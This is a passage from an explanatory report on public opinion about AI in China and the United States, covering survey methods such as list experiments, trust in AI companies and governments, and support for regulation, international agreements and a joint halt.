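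The two explanations imply different regional patterns. If good experiences with technology cause the optimism, people in the northeast should be clearly less optimistic than people on the southern coast. If fear of missing out causes it, people in the northeast should be about as eager to adopt AI, but more anxious. The national averages from Ipsos and KPMG can't test this, but a survey with large samples from both regions and separate questions about hope and fear could.

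Regular use of AI is another possible explanation for the optimism. In the KPMG survey, more than 80% of Chinese employees used AI regularly at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. People may lose their fear of a tool once they find it useful. But optimists are also quicker to adopt new tools, and some employees may be required to use AI, so high use could be a result of optimism or have little to do with it.

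Wang suggests that the way Chinese officials and company leaders talk about AI also matters. State media present technology as the remedy for a century of humiliation by foreign powers, and schoolchildren learn that China suffered because it missed the industrial revolution. In an experiment on the effect of news coverage, CISS asked respondents to rate the United States from 0 to 100. Some first read positive, neutral or negative news reports about US-China trade, and others read nothing. The average rating was 41 among those who read nothing, 48 after positive reports, 50 after neutral ones and 35 after negative ones.

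A single reading left the positive and negative groups 13 points apart. CISS measured opinions of the United States immediately after the reading, so the experiment can't show how years of favourable coverage affect opinions of AI. State promotion also has limits. In January 2026, state media remade a popular 1999 song about Windows 98 as a tribute to AI and robots, and the remake flopped.

People may also worry less about AI because they trust the state to control it. Corvino and Li note that in other countries, people who are optimistic about AI usually want less regulation of it. In their survey, at least 65% of students believed both that AI would do more good than harm and that the government should regulate it. Perhaps they were optimistic because they expected effective rules. They might equally have liked AI for its own sake and supported regulation because they generally believed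 the state should supervise important industries.

The samples probably exaggerate Chinese optimism but don't fully account for it. Online surveys in emerging economies overrepresent young, urban and educated people, but Stanford HAI reports that the differences between countries in the KPMG survey remained after its researchers adjusted for age and education. A rough calculation suggests the same for the Ipsos survey, in which 87% of Chinese respondents saw more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 45% of Americans. If the panel represented only three quarters of Chinese adults and the other quarter answered as Americans did, the national figure would still be about 77%.

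The enthusiasm is probably real in the sense that most Chinese people would call AI a good thing. But people can say AI has "more benefits than drawbacks" because they enjoy it or because they believe they cannot do without it, so it is much less certain that they would still call it good if they thought they could refuse it.

### Who answers, and in what words

Foreign researchers used to have better ways to sample Chinese opinion. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex 2025) describes the 2000s as probably the golden age of survey research there. In that decade, Chinese and Western universities ran large face-to-face surveys together and used GPS to find households that official lists missed. These projects needed substantial cooperation from the Chinese government, and such collaboration has become harder over the past ten years. Researchers now rely increasingly on opt-in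 panels, where respondents tend to be young, urban and educated and Communist Party members are often overrepresented.

Weighting cannot correct for a group that is entirely missing from the sample. Truex has never seen a survey that adequately represented Tibetans or Uyghurs. CISS set quotas for rural residents, but villagers who fill in online surveys may be more like city dwellers than like their neighbours.

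Some people also skip questions. Truex and a colleague used the rates of "don't know" and missing answers to estimate that about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in a survey. Women, older people, rural residents and people with little education skip such questions more often. People born in the late 1980s and early 1990s skip them about as often as people in rich democracies do. Online surveys therefore overrepresent the people who answer most readily.

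Translation can also change what a question means. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a question about "AI safety" may make one respondent think of an uncontrollable machine and another of foreign hackers. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI", a term for AI that changes society as deeply as the industrial revolution did, so they used the Chinese for "frontier AI" instead. A student who knew that term from news about the latest chatbot could have a much smaller change in mind.

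Some respondents may also treat a survey as an exam. Truex quotes the economist Yasheng Huang, who has done many surveys in China and found that people sometimes try to guess the standard answer. They may do so even if they aren't afraid. Students learn official ideology for school tests, and a questionnaire full of political statements looks much like another test.

### How a list experiment works

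To see how a list experiment uncovers hidden opinions, suppose 1,000 Chinese adults take part in an invented one about racing. A computer assigns 500 of them at random to a group that sees three harmless statements:

- I enjoy cooking.
- I would like to live by the sea.
- I prefer trains to planes.

Respondents in one group see three statements and report how many they agree with, but not which ones. The other 500 see the same three and a fourth, "China should slow down AI to make it safer, even if the United States gets ahead," and also report only how many they agree with.

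Say the average is 1.40 in the first group and 1.75 in the second. Because the computer formed the groups at random, both should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The fourth statement must account for the difference:

share who agree = 1.75 − 1.40 = 0.35, or 35%

If only 15% agree when an interviewer asks them directly, about 20% of the population is hiding that view. Someone who answers "2" doesn't reveal which two of the four statements they agree with. But an answer of "4" reveals that the person agrees with every statement, so researchers choose harmless statements that few people would all accept.

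Privacy costs precision. If the typical spread of the answers (the standard deviation) is 0.9, the margin of error for the estimate is

1.96 × √(0.9²/500 + 0.9²/500) = 0.11, or 11 points

A direct question put to a simple random sample of 1,000 people has a margin of error of at most about 3 percentage points. A list experiment would need around 13,000 people to match that precision.

Careless answers can also skew the list results. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 with three statements and 2 with four, so the list counts half of them as supporters of the sensitive statement. If 95% of attentive people truly support a leader and a fifth of the sample answers at random, the list would put support at 86% (0.8 × 95 plus 0.2 × 50). If the careless fifth also said "yes" to the direct question, as bogus respondents tend to, direct support would be 96%. The 10-point gap would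 look like fear of answering candidly, even though nobody had hidden their views.

### How much people conceal

List experiments, which ask people how many items on a list apply to them but not which ones, have found that people in China overstate their support for the government, though estimates of how much vary. Carter, Carter and Schick found one of the largest gaps. Truex reports that about 95% of the respondents in their survey supported President Xi Jinping when asked directly, compared with between 65% and 70% in the list experiment. Leaving out respondents who seemed inattentive did not change the results substantially, so carelessness probably explains little of the gap. Some respondents may have feared that the authorities were monitoring the online survey and given a safe number in the list experiment too, in which case true support was even lower.

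An earlier study, *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022), suggests less concealment. The researchers surveyed 1,602 internet users in spring 2018, shortly after China removed its presidential term limit. They asked about three subjects both directly and with lists, and compared their results with a face-to-face national survey that Wenfang Tang had analysed.

| Subject | Asked directly | List experiment | Gap | Source |
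|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in central government, 2012–13 (Tang) | 92% | 88% | 4 points | Nicholson and Huang |
| Trust in central government, 2018 | 90% | 77% | 14 points | Nicholson and Huang |
| Trust in local government, 2018 | 72% | 67% | 5 points | Nicholson and Huang |
| Support for removing the term limit, 2018 | 60% | 37% | 23 points | Nicholson and Huang |
| Support for Xi Jinping (Carter, Carter and Schick) | About 95% | 65–70% | 25–30 points | Truex |

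The gap seems to grow over time, from 4 points in Tang's survey to 25 or more in the most recent one. Nicholson and Huang think trust in the central government may have become a more sensitive subject after Tang's survey. But two other online list experiments, published in 2018 and 2019, found gaps of 28 and 25 points, about twice as large as Nicholson and Huang's from the same period. Those studies did not weight their samples, and each had different participants. The subject probably also matters, since a statement about Xi personally is riskier to reject than one about "the central government".

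These studies agree more about how much support remains after the correction. Hickel's *Support for government in China*, which argues that the support is mostly genuine, compares five of them. In each, a majority still trusted or supported the national leadership, and the lowest estimate was 62%. Truex also concludes that the Communist Party has broad support, though far from the near-unanimity it claims. No one has yet run a well-designed list experiment on a nationally representative sample recent enough to settle the size of the gap.

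Nicholson and Huang's result on the term limit shows that a national decision can lack majority support even when most people trust the government that made it. They could not establish that a majority opposed the change, because the margin of error around 37% extended above 50%. Still, respondents distinguished between trusting the leadership and agreeing with it, which they could hardly have done if they were just repeating approved answers.

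Respondents had motives besides fear for overstating trust. People who habitually adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others, so people may express trust partly out of politeness. Respondents with high incomes also overstated it, while those with low incomes did not. Nicholson and Huang suggest that people who have done well under the system have more to lose. Answers from online panels, whose members tend to be educated and urban, may therefore be more exaggerated than those from a national sample.

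### Which questions about AI are sensitive

None of these list experiments concerned AI, so nobody has measured how much people conceal about it. The 5-point gap for local government and the 23-point gap for the term limit suggest that people conceal more when a question concerns national leaders and their decisions.

Worry about jobs is probably safe to admit because it criticises no leader, and many Chinese respondents do admit to it. Fear of catastrophe also seems fairly safe to admit, because prominent Chinese experts express it in public. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of extinction from AI, collects such statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), including one that AI could eventually cause human extinction. In July 2024 the party leadership also called for a system to oversee AI safety. Censorship is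 therefore unlikely to explain the students' low level of concern about extinction, although official optimism may have shaped what they believe.

The students were even willing to name surveillance or loss of privacy as the AI risk that concerned them most. It received 27% of first choices, more than any other risk, although China's government runs an extensive system of cameras and facial recognition. The students had also given their WeChat accounts, which were needed for payment and could identify them. Some may have been thinking of data collection by companies, which is much safer to complain about.

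Questions about government regulation and cooperation with the United States are more politically sensitive, as Corvino and Li acknowledge, because the government favours both. This could have inflated the 85% of students who wanted regulation and the 61% who rejected the claim that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries. As a rough test, if students had overstated their support for regulation by 30 points, the largest list-experiment gap in the table, a majority of 55% would remain. A 14-point overstatement on cooperation would reduce the 61% to 47%, short of a majority.

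Subtracting the same 30 points from Ipsos's 87% figure for Chinese optimism gives 57%, still well above the American figure of less than 45%. This correction is probably too large, since calling AI products useful is much less political than supporting Xi.

Criticism of national strategy would be the hardest to measure. The party leadership lists AI among eight technologies critical to modernising the country, so saying China should slow down means disagreeing with a central policy. Adding "even if the United States gets ahead" would also make the statement sound unpatriotic. But official media reject the idea of an AI race, and the government says it wants both development and safety, so a respondent looking for the standard answer to a question about racing might not know what it is.

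Chinese respondents sometimes depart from the most assertive position on national strategy. Truex describes an online survey of more than 2,000 Chinese citizens about Taiwan, which the Chinese government claims and has never ruled out taking by force. About 55% considered armed unification acceptable, and the same share accepted the status quo. Patriotic pressure may have inflated support for armed unification, but that support was still far below the 95% that Xi receives in direct questions.

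The seven-country experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg gave respondents some protection, so the even split it found in China between safety and innovation probably reflects fairly candid answers. A list experiment that included a statement about slowing down AI, given to large samples in both countries, would protect respondents better. It would also be the first survey of the Chinese public on the trade-off between racing and safety.

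## Trust in AI companies and in government

Whether people want rules for AI or a race to build it, they have to rely on whoever would carry that out. Most Americans distrust AI, the leaders of AI companies and the government's ability to regulate AI. Chinese respondents express high trust in AI and in business leaders, but there is hardly any direct evidence on whether they trust their government to regulate AI. The available evidence gives little support to the idea that distrust of AI companies creates the demand for rules.

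### Trust in the technology

Edelman, a public relations firm, surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025 for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). In China, 87% of respondents trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States. Since November 2023, trust had risen by 9 points in China and 2 points in the United States.

Other American polls give similar results. YouGov (2026) found in February that 58% of Americans had little or no trust in AI, while about a third trusted it at least a fair amount. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 31% trusted AI to make fair and unbiased decisions, but only 2% trusted it fully (Vigers and Lall).

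Many people who trust AI do not embrace its growing use. In China, 54% of Edelman's respondents said they embraced it, so at least 33% trusted AI but did not embrace its growing use. Among Americans who trusted AI, 43% embraced its growing use and 14% rejected it, compared with 3% and 74% of those who distrusted AI.

Among respondents who trusted AI, 85% of those in China agreed that they felt forced to accept generative AI, compared with 48% of those in the United States. Some of the Chinese respondents may have agreed out of habit, but the result fits Asterisk's argument that many Chinese people adopt AI because they fear being left behind.

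### Companies and their leaders

Someone can trust a chatbot to translate a letter correctly but not trust the company behind it with the letter. Trust in the technology is mostly about whether it works, while trust in a company is also about how it handles people's data, whether it admits to problems, and whether it would delay a profitable product that turned out to be dangerous.

Edelman asked people who used AI less than once a month why they avoided it, and let them choose several reasons. In China, 5% of these people said they did not trust the technology, 19% worried about how AI companies would use their data and 28% worried that their data would not be kept private. In the United States, 43% distrusted the technology, 36% worried about how companies would use their data and 44% worried about privacy. The Chinese group may have been small, since most people there use AI more often,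 but its members were more likely to cite worries about their data than distrust of AI itself.

Americans express the least trust when they are asked about the people in charge. In September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (45% had none at all and 29% had not much), while 3% trusted them a lot. When Pew Research Center asked about the companies in February, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, according to The Next Web (2026). The 15-point difference could come from asking about leaders rather than companies, from other differences in wording, or from the serious incidents that several AI companies disclosed over the summer.

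Trust also depends on how specific the question is. In the 2018 survey by Zhang and Dafoe, 44% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in "tech companies" to develop AI in the public interest. They had less confidence in individual large companies to manage AI. Facebook ranked lowest, with more than four in ten expressing no confidence in it, but the survey took place shortly after a scandal over its users' data. Familiarity can also increase trust. Half of American employees told Edelman that they trusted their own chief executive to tell the truth about generative AI, while only 27% of Americans said the same of chief executives in general.

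That question about telling the truth is the best available comparison of whom people in the two countries believe.

| Trusted to tell the truth about generative AI | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Friends and family | 88% | 71% |
| Scientists who study AI | 87% | 53% |
| Technical experts at companies that help develop AI | 87% | 43% |
| Online personalities who focus on technology | 84% | 27% |
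| Chief executives | 83% | 27% |
| Government regulators | Not asked | 25% |
| Government leaders | Not asked | 24% |

Americans were 26 points more likely to believe a scientist who studies AI than a chief executive, and 10 points more likely to believe that scientist than an expert at a company helping to develop AI. Chinese respondents barely distinguished between sources. Their trust ranged only from 80% to 88% across the full list, and they believed online personalities about as often as chief executives. Scores this high and this similar probably largely reflect a general willingness to trust, or a habit of choosing high numbers, which Lundgren and Tallberg also noticed among their Chinese respondents.

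A question with two opposing answers avoids that habit. Edelman asked people whether business leaders were more likely to be honest with employees about job cuts caused by generative AI, or not to be. In China, 61% expected honesty, compared with 30% in the United States. That gap is 31 points, compared with 56 points on the question about chief executives telling the truth. Job cuts are a harder test of honesty than AI in general, so the format may not explain all of the difference between the two gaps. But the gap between Chinese and American trust in business leaders is probably much smaller than the table suggests.

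### Who should write the rules

Few Americans want each AI company to regulate itself. Vigers and Lall report that 54% thought the government should create rules for companies developing AI, 53% thought companies should create a shared set of rules, and 16% thought each company should be allowed to create its own. These shares add up to 123%, so many people must have chosen more than one answer, and support for shared industry rules did not necessarily mean opposition to government rules.

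Opinions were clearer on who should test AI systems before release. Seventy-two percent chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the companies themselves. Independent testers may appeal to people who doubt both the companies and the government. That appeal could also help explain the broad support for "independent safety standards" in Quinnipiac's survey, since the question did not say who would set or enforce them.

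In December 2025, a Fox News poll asked registered voters to choose a single regulator for AI. According to Balara, 28% chose the tech industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, while about one in ten wanted no regulation. The industry came first only because support for government was split among three options, which together drew 61%, more than twice the industry's share.

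Voters who wanted the industry to monitor itself did not necessarily want faster development. Women and younger voters leaned towards self-monitoring, yet they were also more inclined to caution. They may have thought that only the companies understood the technology well enough to control it, or that politicians would control it badly.

### Confidence in the government

Americans have slightly less confidence in their government than in AI companies. In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). So at least 26% doubted both. The true share is probably much larger, because people who distrust one institution often distrust others.

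How much Americans distrust their government on AI depends on the question. Stanford HAI reports that in a spring 2025 survey by Pew Research Center, 47% of Americans distrusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 44% trusted it, while 43% trusted the European Union to do so. In an Ipsos survey from the same spring, only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country ranked. The average across countries was 54%, and the highest was Singapore's 81%.

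People with low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI may fear either too little regulation or too much. A 2025 survey by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, an academic polling project, distinguished between the two worries. Stanford HAI reports that 41% of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% thought it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. In every state, more people feared weak regulation than excessive regulation.

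Confidence also depends on who is in power. In March 2025, two months after Trump returned to office, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to The Next Web. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) found that Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI. Democrats were not less confident when Pew asked the question in 2024, under President Biden. Many respondents are evidently judging the current administration as well as the government's general competence.

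Neither party has gained much from this distrust. Labow reports that in September 2026, 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. Twenty-three percent trusted the Democrats to do a better job on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans, and 39% trusted neither party to do a good job.

There are no comparable figures for China, because Edelman did not ask Chinese respondents about government leaders or regulators, and China is missing from the Ipsos ranking. Edelman did ask what would make people more enthusiastic about generative AI, and 64% of Chinese respondents said it would help if they fully trusted the people regulating it. This is only weak evidence that many do not yet fully trust regulators, because between 62% and 73% said the same of every other item on the list.

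Other evidence on China is indirect. In the seven-country experiment, Chinese respondents clearly preferred that the government, rather than technology firms, write AI rules, but someone can prefer the government to companies without trusting it much. General trust in the central government is high even in list experiments. But regulating AI also requires technical skill, and people can trust a government's intentions while doubting its technical ability.

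Interviews suggest that some Chinese users trust domestic AI companies because they trust the state behind them. In Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?*, an office worker in Shanghai said she preferred the Chinese chatbot Doubao because she could defend her rights as a Chinese citizen if something went wrong, whereas she would not know whom to call if her data leaked to the United States. The interviews are too few to show how common this reasoning is.

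### Does distrust increase support for regulation?

Lundgren and Tallberg did not find that support for AI regulation was highest among people who trusted technology companies least. That pattern would be expected if distrust of the companies made people want regulation. They compared people with different levels of confidence in technology companies and in their national government, adjusting for country, age, education, income, knowledge of AI and several other differences.

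On the 7-point scale, people with high trust in technology firms supported regulation 0.13 points more than people with low trust. The standard error was 0.08, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The result for trust in government was almost the same, at 0.12 points. By comparison, people who saw AI as a risk supported regulation 0.63 points more than people who saw it as an opportunity.

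Lundgren and Tallberg also ran the analysis with a simpler outcome, whether someone agreed at all that AI requires regulation. People with high trust in technology firms had about 30% higher odds of agreeing, a statistically significant difference. Trust and support for regulation may therefore be linked, but in the opposite direction from the one the distrust argument predicts.

The analysis could still have missed a real effect of distrust, because it also adjusted for how risky people considered AI. Suppose a woman wants strict rules because her distrust of AI companies led her to conclude that their products are dangerous. The analysis compares her with people who consider AI equally dangerous, including some who trust the companies, so it excludes this effect of her distrust. The study also combined seven countries, so the overall result could be close to zero if distrust increased support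 for regulation in the United States and reduced it elsewhere.

In a 2018 survey, Zhang and Dafoe tested whether trust in various institutions predicted support for developing AI, not for regulating it. They found no link for companies, international bodies or the American government, and every estimate was within 0.03 points of zero on a scale from −2 to 2. This surprised them, because people who trust the institutions behind genetically modified food and nanotechnology tend to be more favourable to those technologies. They had not planned the analysis in advance. Most Americans in 2018 had never used a chatbot, so opinions may have become more connected to trust since then.

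Gallup's survey asked Americans to choose between rules and speed in AI development. Vigers and Lall report that 30% of people who preferred rules trusted AI, compared with 56% of those who preferred speed. Multiplying each group's size by its rate of trust shows that about 77% of Americans who trusted AI preferred rules and 16% preferred speed, compared with about 81% and 6% of everyone else. People who trusted AI were therefore almost three times as likely to choose speed, but most still wanted rules because nearly nine times as many people preferred rules overall. These figures are for trust in the technology, and Gallup published no such breakdown for trust in companies.

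Trust seems to affect whom people want as a regulator. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, people with more confidence in their government had a stronger preference for government rules over rules written by firms. People with more confidence in technology companies had a weaker preference, but still slightly favored government rules. These comparisons were exploratory, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

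These results fit earlier research on other industries, which Zhang and Dafoe review. Aghion and colleagues found in 2010 that people who distrust others in general are more supportive of government regulation, even when they think the government is corrupt. Pitlik and Kouba found in 2015 that people prefer government regulation if they trust the government more than they trust major companies.

That would explain why Americans in the seven-country experiment only slightly preferred government rules to company rules, even though three quarters of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies. If people distrust government and companies about equally, they have little reason to prefer either one's rules.

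### What distrust means for racing

Racing would require Americans to accept less caution from companies whose leaders they mostly distrust, which should make it harder to persuade them. But distrust of the government also weakens the case for safety rules. Suppose a voter believes that a safety rule would halve the risk of a serious accident if the government enforced it properly, but sees only a one-in-five chance of proper enforcement. The rule would then reduce the risk by just 10% on average (one fifth of 50%). A voter who is also certain that the rule would slow American companies down could prefer racing, even while fearing those companies.

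Few Americans seem to reason this way. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found in early 2026 that 65% of adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and a Pew poll found that 67% had little or no confidence in its ability to do so. If both polls are accurate, at least 32% of adults held both opinions. Some of them may lack confidence because the government has failed to act.

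Democrats trusted the government less than Republicans did in 2025, but they were more likely to prefer rules for AI to faster development in Gallup's survey that year. This shows that a group can have little faith in the current regulators and still strongly support regulation. It doesn't show that distrust made Democrats want rules, because differences between parties have many causes.

The seven-country experiment allows a more direct test because it randomly varied who would write the rules. If people thought safety rules were worthless when companies wrote them, they should have cared less about safety in those cases. Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety over innovation was only 1.3 points stronger when the government wrote the rules, a difference that chance could explain. A more detailed analysis put the difference at 2.3 points, which was statistically significant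 but small next to the overall 12-point preference for safety. People apparently wanted safety as a goal regardless of who was responsible for it.

None of these tests mentioned a rival. Someone who distrusts American AI companies may distrust Chinese ones even more and prefer an American lead for that reason. To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people how much they trust the companies and the government, and whether they would accept stricter rules if China might take the lead.

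Zhang and Dafoe found that in 2018, 49% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in the military to develop AI in the public interest, about the same share as for university researchers and slightly more than for technology companies. Distrust of company leaders might therefore matter less if the American government presented racing as a military programme instead of asking voters to rely on the companies.

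## Support for international agreements on AI

An international agreement on AI would require people to rely on a foreign government as well as their own. Pollsters use the word "cooperation" for at least four different arrangements:

- **Developing AI with allies** pools the engineers, chips and money of friendly countries.
- **Shared safety standards** commit several countries to the same tests or rules, with or without China.
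- **A treaty with China** binds the two main rivals to limits on particular uses or systems.
- **A joint halt** stops work on the most advanced systems in both countries at once.

Americans clearly favour working with allies. There is less evidence on the other three, and support depends heavily on whether people expect China to keep its promises.

### Working with allies

In Gallup's 2025 survey, Americans preferred working with allies to working alone by more than four to one. Vigers and Lall report that 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% independently. The remaining quarter presumably had no opinion. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to favor the broad coalition (58% to 30%), but only 19% of Republicans wanted the country to work alone.

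These answers don't show support for restraint, because a coalition could be a way of racing against China with more resources. In the same survey, 79% considered it important to have more advanced AI than other countries, so at least 40% wanted both a lead and allies (79 + 61 − 100).

Few Americans want their companies to share AI research with Chinese companies. YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) found that in May 2026, 10% of adult citizens thought American companies should do so, 53% thought they should not and 36% were unsure. More people, 39%, supported sharing medical research. General hostility to China can't explain all of this reluctance, because 35% wanted a closer relationship with China and only 15% a more distant one. Many people probably see AI research as an advantage worth protecting. But two countries can agree by treaty to limit a technology without showing each other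 how to build it.

### Who should oversee advanced AI

Two surveys from 2025 seem to disagree about whether Americans want international oversight. One is the RAND survey of 2,000 adults that also asked about the importance of American leadership. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports that 78% rated monitoring of the most capable AI systems at 6 or higher out of 10. RAND then asked whom people would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. Among those who chose an institution, more than half picked a multinational or public-private partnership.

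In the other survey, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and Ipsos asked 1,022 adults in June 2025 who should be most responsible for regulating advanced technologies such as AI and quantum computing. Smeltz and El Baz report in *Americans Favor Greater AI and Quantum Regulation* that 26% chose a consortium of specialist researchers, 21% the federal government, 7% technology companies and only 5% international organisations.

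The RAND result is weaker evidence of public support for international oversight than it first appears, because the combined majority includes people who chose a public-private partnership. Such a partnership can be entirely American, so these respondents may not want any foreign involvement. RAND also did not say which countries would belong to the multinational partnership. Someone who imagined Britain and Japan as partners might have answered differently if China had been included.

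The most common answer in the RAND survey was "none of the above", which Sargent and colleagues treat as giving no opinion. Some respondents may have meant it literally because they trusted none of the institutions listed, which would fit the widespread distrust of companies and government. They were not rejecting oversight, since "no oversight necessary" was a separate option.

Sargent and colleagues also used the survey answers to model how concern about Chinese leadership in AI relates to these choices. With each extra point of concern, the odds of choosing the American government rather than "none of the above" were about 14% higher (a log-odds coefficient of 0.135). The odds of choosing a multinational partnership were about 4% lower (−0.046), a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

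These estimates allow a comparison of two people who differ only in their concern about China, one rating it 5 and the other 10. The more worried person's odds of choosing the American government over a multinational partnership are higher by a factor of

e^(5 × (0.135 + 0.046)) = e^0.905, or about 2.5

Concern about monitoring is associated with the opposite preference. The estimates for each extra point of importance are 0.208 for a multinational partnership and 0.111 for the American government, so the odds of choosing the partnership over the government are about 1.6 times as high for a person who rates monitoring 10 instead of 5. People worried about the Chinese threat and people worried about the danger of the technology therefore seem to favor different institutions. The model can't establish that either concern causes the choice, but it helps explain why advocates of national control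 talk about China, while advocates of international oversight talk about risk.

People who rated American leadership as more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership instead of "none of the above", though they were even more likely to choose the American government.

### Approving of something without preferring it

Only 5% of Americans want international organisations to have the main responsibility for regulating advanced technology, according to the Chicago Council, but most support an international agreement on autonomous weapons. In August 2025, the Program for Public Consultation found that 74% favoured a treaty banning the development of weapons that fire without human control, with an international agency to enforce the ban.

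The two opinions are consistent because a respondent can approve of any number of proposals but can name only one body as "most responsible". Suppose that 80 of every 100 people approve of both national and international rules, and the other 20 want neither. If asked about international rules alone, 80% would support them. If made to choose between the two levels, respondents could still split evenly, as Americans did in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment.

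People may also want different levels of government to do different jobs. A voter could want Congress to regulate AI in hospitals and a treaty to limit autonomous weapons. Most treaties depend on national laws anyway, because the countries that sign them have to apply the limits to their own companies and armies.

Opinions on who should regulate were also still forming in 2025. In that year's Chicago Council survey, 37% of adults did not know enough to say whether there was too much or too little regulation of advanced technology. By July 2026 that figure had fallen to 16%, according to *Americans Say AI Benefits Are Not Worth the Risks* (El Baz and Bach, 2026), and the share who wanted more regulation had risen from 44% to 52%. Preferences about international organisations may also have shifted as more people formed a view, so the 5% deserves less weight than a more recent figure would.

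### A treaty with China

Americans have become more open to dealing with China in general. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reports that 57% favoured friendly cooperation and engagement with China in the Chicago Council's annual survey in July 2026, while 40% favoured limiting the growth of Chinese power. Americans' average rating of their feelings towards China, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive), rose from 26 in August 2024 to 39.

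Republicans who identify with Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement are an exception, with 63% preferring to limit Chinese power, while 57% of other Republicans preferred cooperation. Trump nevertheless agreed with Xi in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). A Republican president may be able to win over voters who would reject the same agreement from a Democrat. But the channel is a much smaller commitment than a treaty, and people who favor cooperation in general may not accept binding limits on American AI.

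The treaty to ban autonomous weapons gives a better idea of how people respond to binding limits. Between 60% and 64% of the Program for Public Consultation's respondents found each argument against the treaty convincing, while 74% to 81% found each argument for it convincing. After judging the arguments, 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats supported the treaty, even though the American government has opposed such a ban and is developing these weapons.

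This result doesn't transfer easily to frontier AI. Autonomous weapons have obvious victims and no everyday benefits, whereas limiting the most capable models might delay medicines or useful software. The proposal also didn't name China, and respondents didn't have to decide what the United States should do if China refused to sign.

Most of the conservative men in Engagious' focus groups who doubted that American rules would restrain China saw the threat from China as a reason to include it in a binding agreement. Focus groups can't show how many voters think this way.

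### Whether China would keep its word

In a poll by America's New Majority Project, conducted no later than July 2024, 74% of Americans did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with potential international agreements to limit the development of AI, including 82% of Republicans and 66% of Democrats. Four percent trusted it a great deal, rising to 16% in Generation Z, the youngest adults, though careless answers may account for some of that difference. Asking about the party instead of the country probably increased distrust somewhat.

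Distrust may have eased a little since then, as feelings towards China have warmed. In March 2026, 17% of adults had confidence in Xi to do the right thing in world affairs, twice the share in 2023, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026). Still, most Americans viewed China negatively, according to Silver and Clancy's *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026). In May, OPB's *As Trump goes to China, what do Americans say about tariffs* (2026) reported that almost 8 in 10 believed China wanted to be the dominant world leader. Axios also reports that 60% of Americans lacked confidence in Trump's approach to relations with China.

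People can distrust China and still want a treaty. If 74% of the public distrusted the party and 74% of the same public supported the weapons treaty, at least 48% held both views. Among Republicans, the minimum is 57% (82 + 75 − 100). These are rough estimates because the polls were at least a year apart and covered different technologies. But Republicans were 16 points more distrustful than Democrats and about as supportive of the treaty, which also suggests that distrust does not rule out support. Some people who distrust China may support the treaty because the proposal includes an enforcement agency.

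A simple calculation shows why enforcement could matter so much. Suppose a voter thinks the United States would gain one unit of safety if both countries kept an agreement, and would lose three units if it complied while China cheated. If *p* is the chance that China complies, the voter should support the agreement when

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 3

which requires *p* to be above 75%. Now suppose that inspectors would detect cheating early enough to cut the loss from three units to one. The same voter would need only a 50% chance of compliance. Inspections could also make China more likely to comply, which would raise *p* itself. But a voter who put the chance of compliance at 10% would still refuse unless inspections reduced the loss to less than a ninth of the gain.

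Americans reacted similarly to nuclear arms control during the Cold War. In a New York Times and CBS News poll in May 1982, 72% favoured a freeze on American and Soviet nuclear weapons when the question didn't mention its terms. Most opposed a freeze if it would leave the Soviet Union stronger, or if either side could cheat without detection.

Satellites could count missile silos, but a government could train an AI model in a data centre that looks like any other, so people may doubt that inspections of AI would work. Foreign inspectors would also visit American laboratories, and Americans who oppose sharing AI research with Chinese companies might object to that. A poll that mentioned only inspections in China would not measure that objection.

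### A joint halt

Most polls about stopping AI, including those by the Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute, leave out what other countries would do. Some respondents may therefore have pictured a worldwide stop and others a stop only in the United States.

*Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, October 2026) reports that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. These voters would not necessarily support a halt. Some might accept a government project, and others might want American companies to stop only if Chinese companies did too.

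A Politico poll published in September 2026, a week before Xi's state visit to Washington, found that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump voters were particularly likely to prioritize keeping a lead. Support for caution was weaker than in the Change Research poll from April, where a majority wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. This difference may be because "slowing down" sounded like a bigger sacrifice than "stricter rules".

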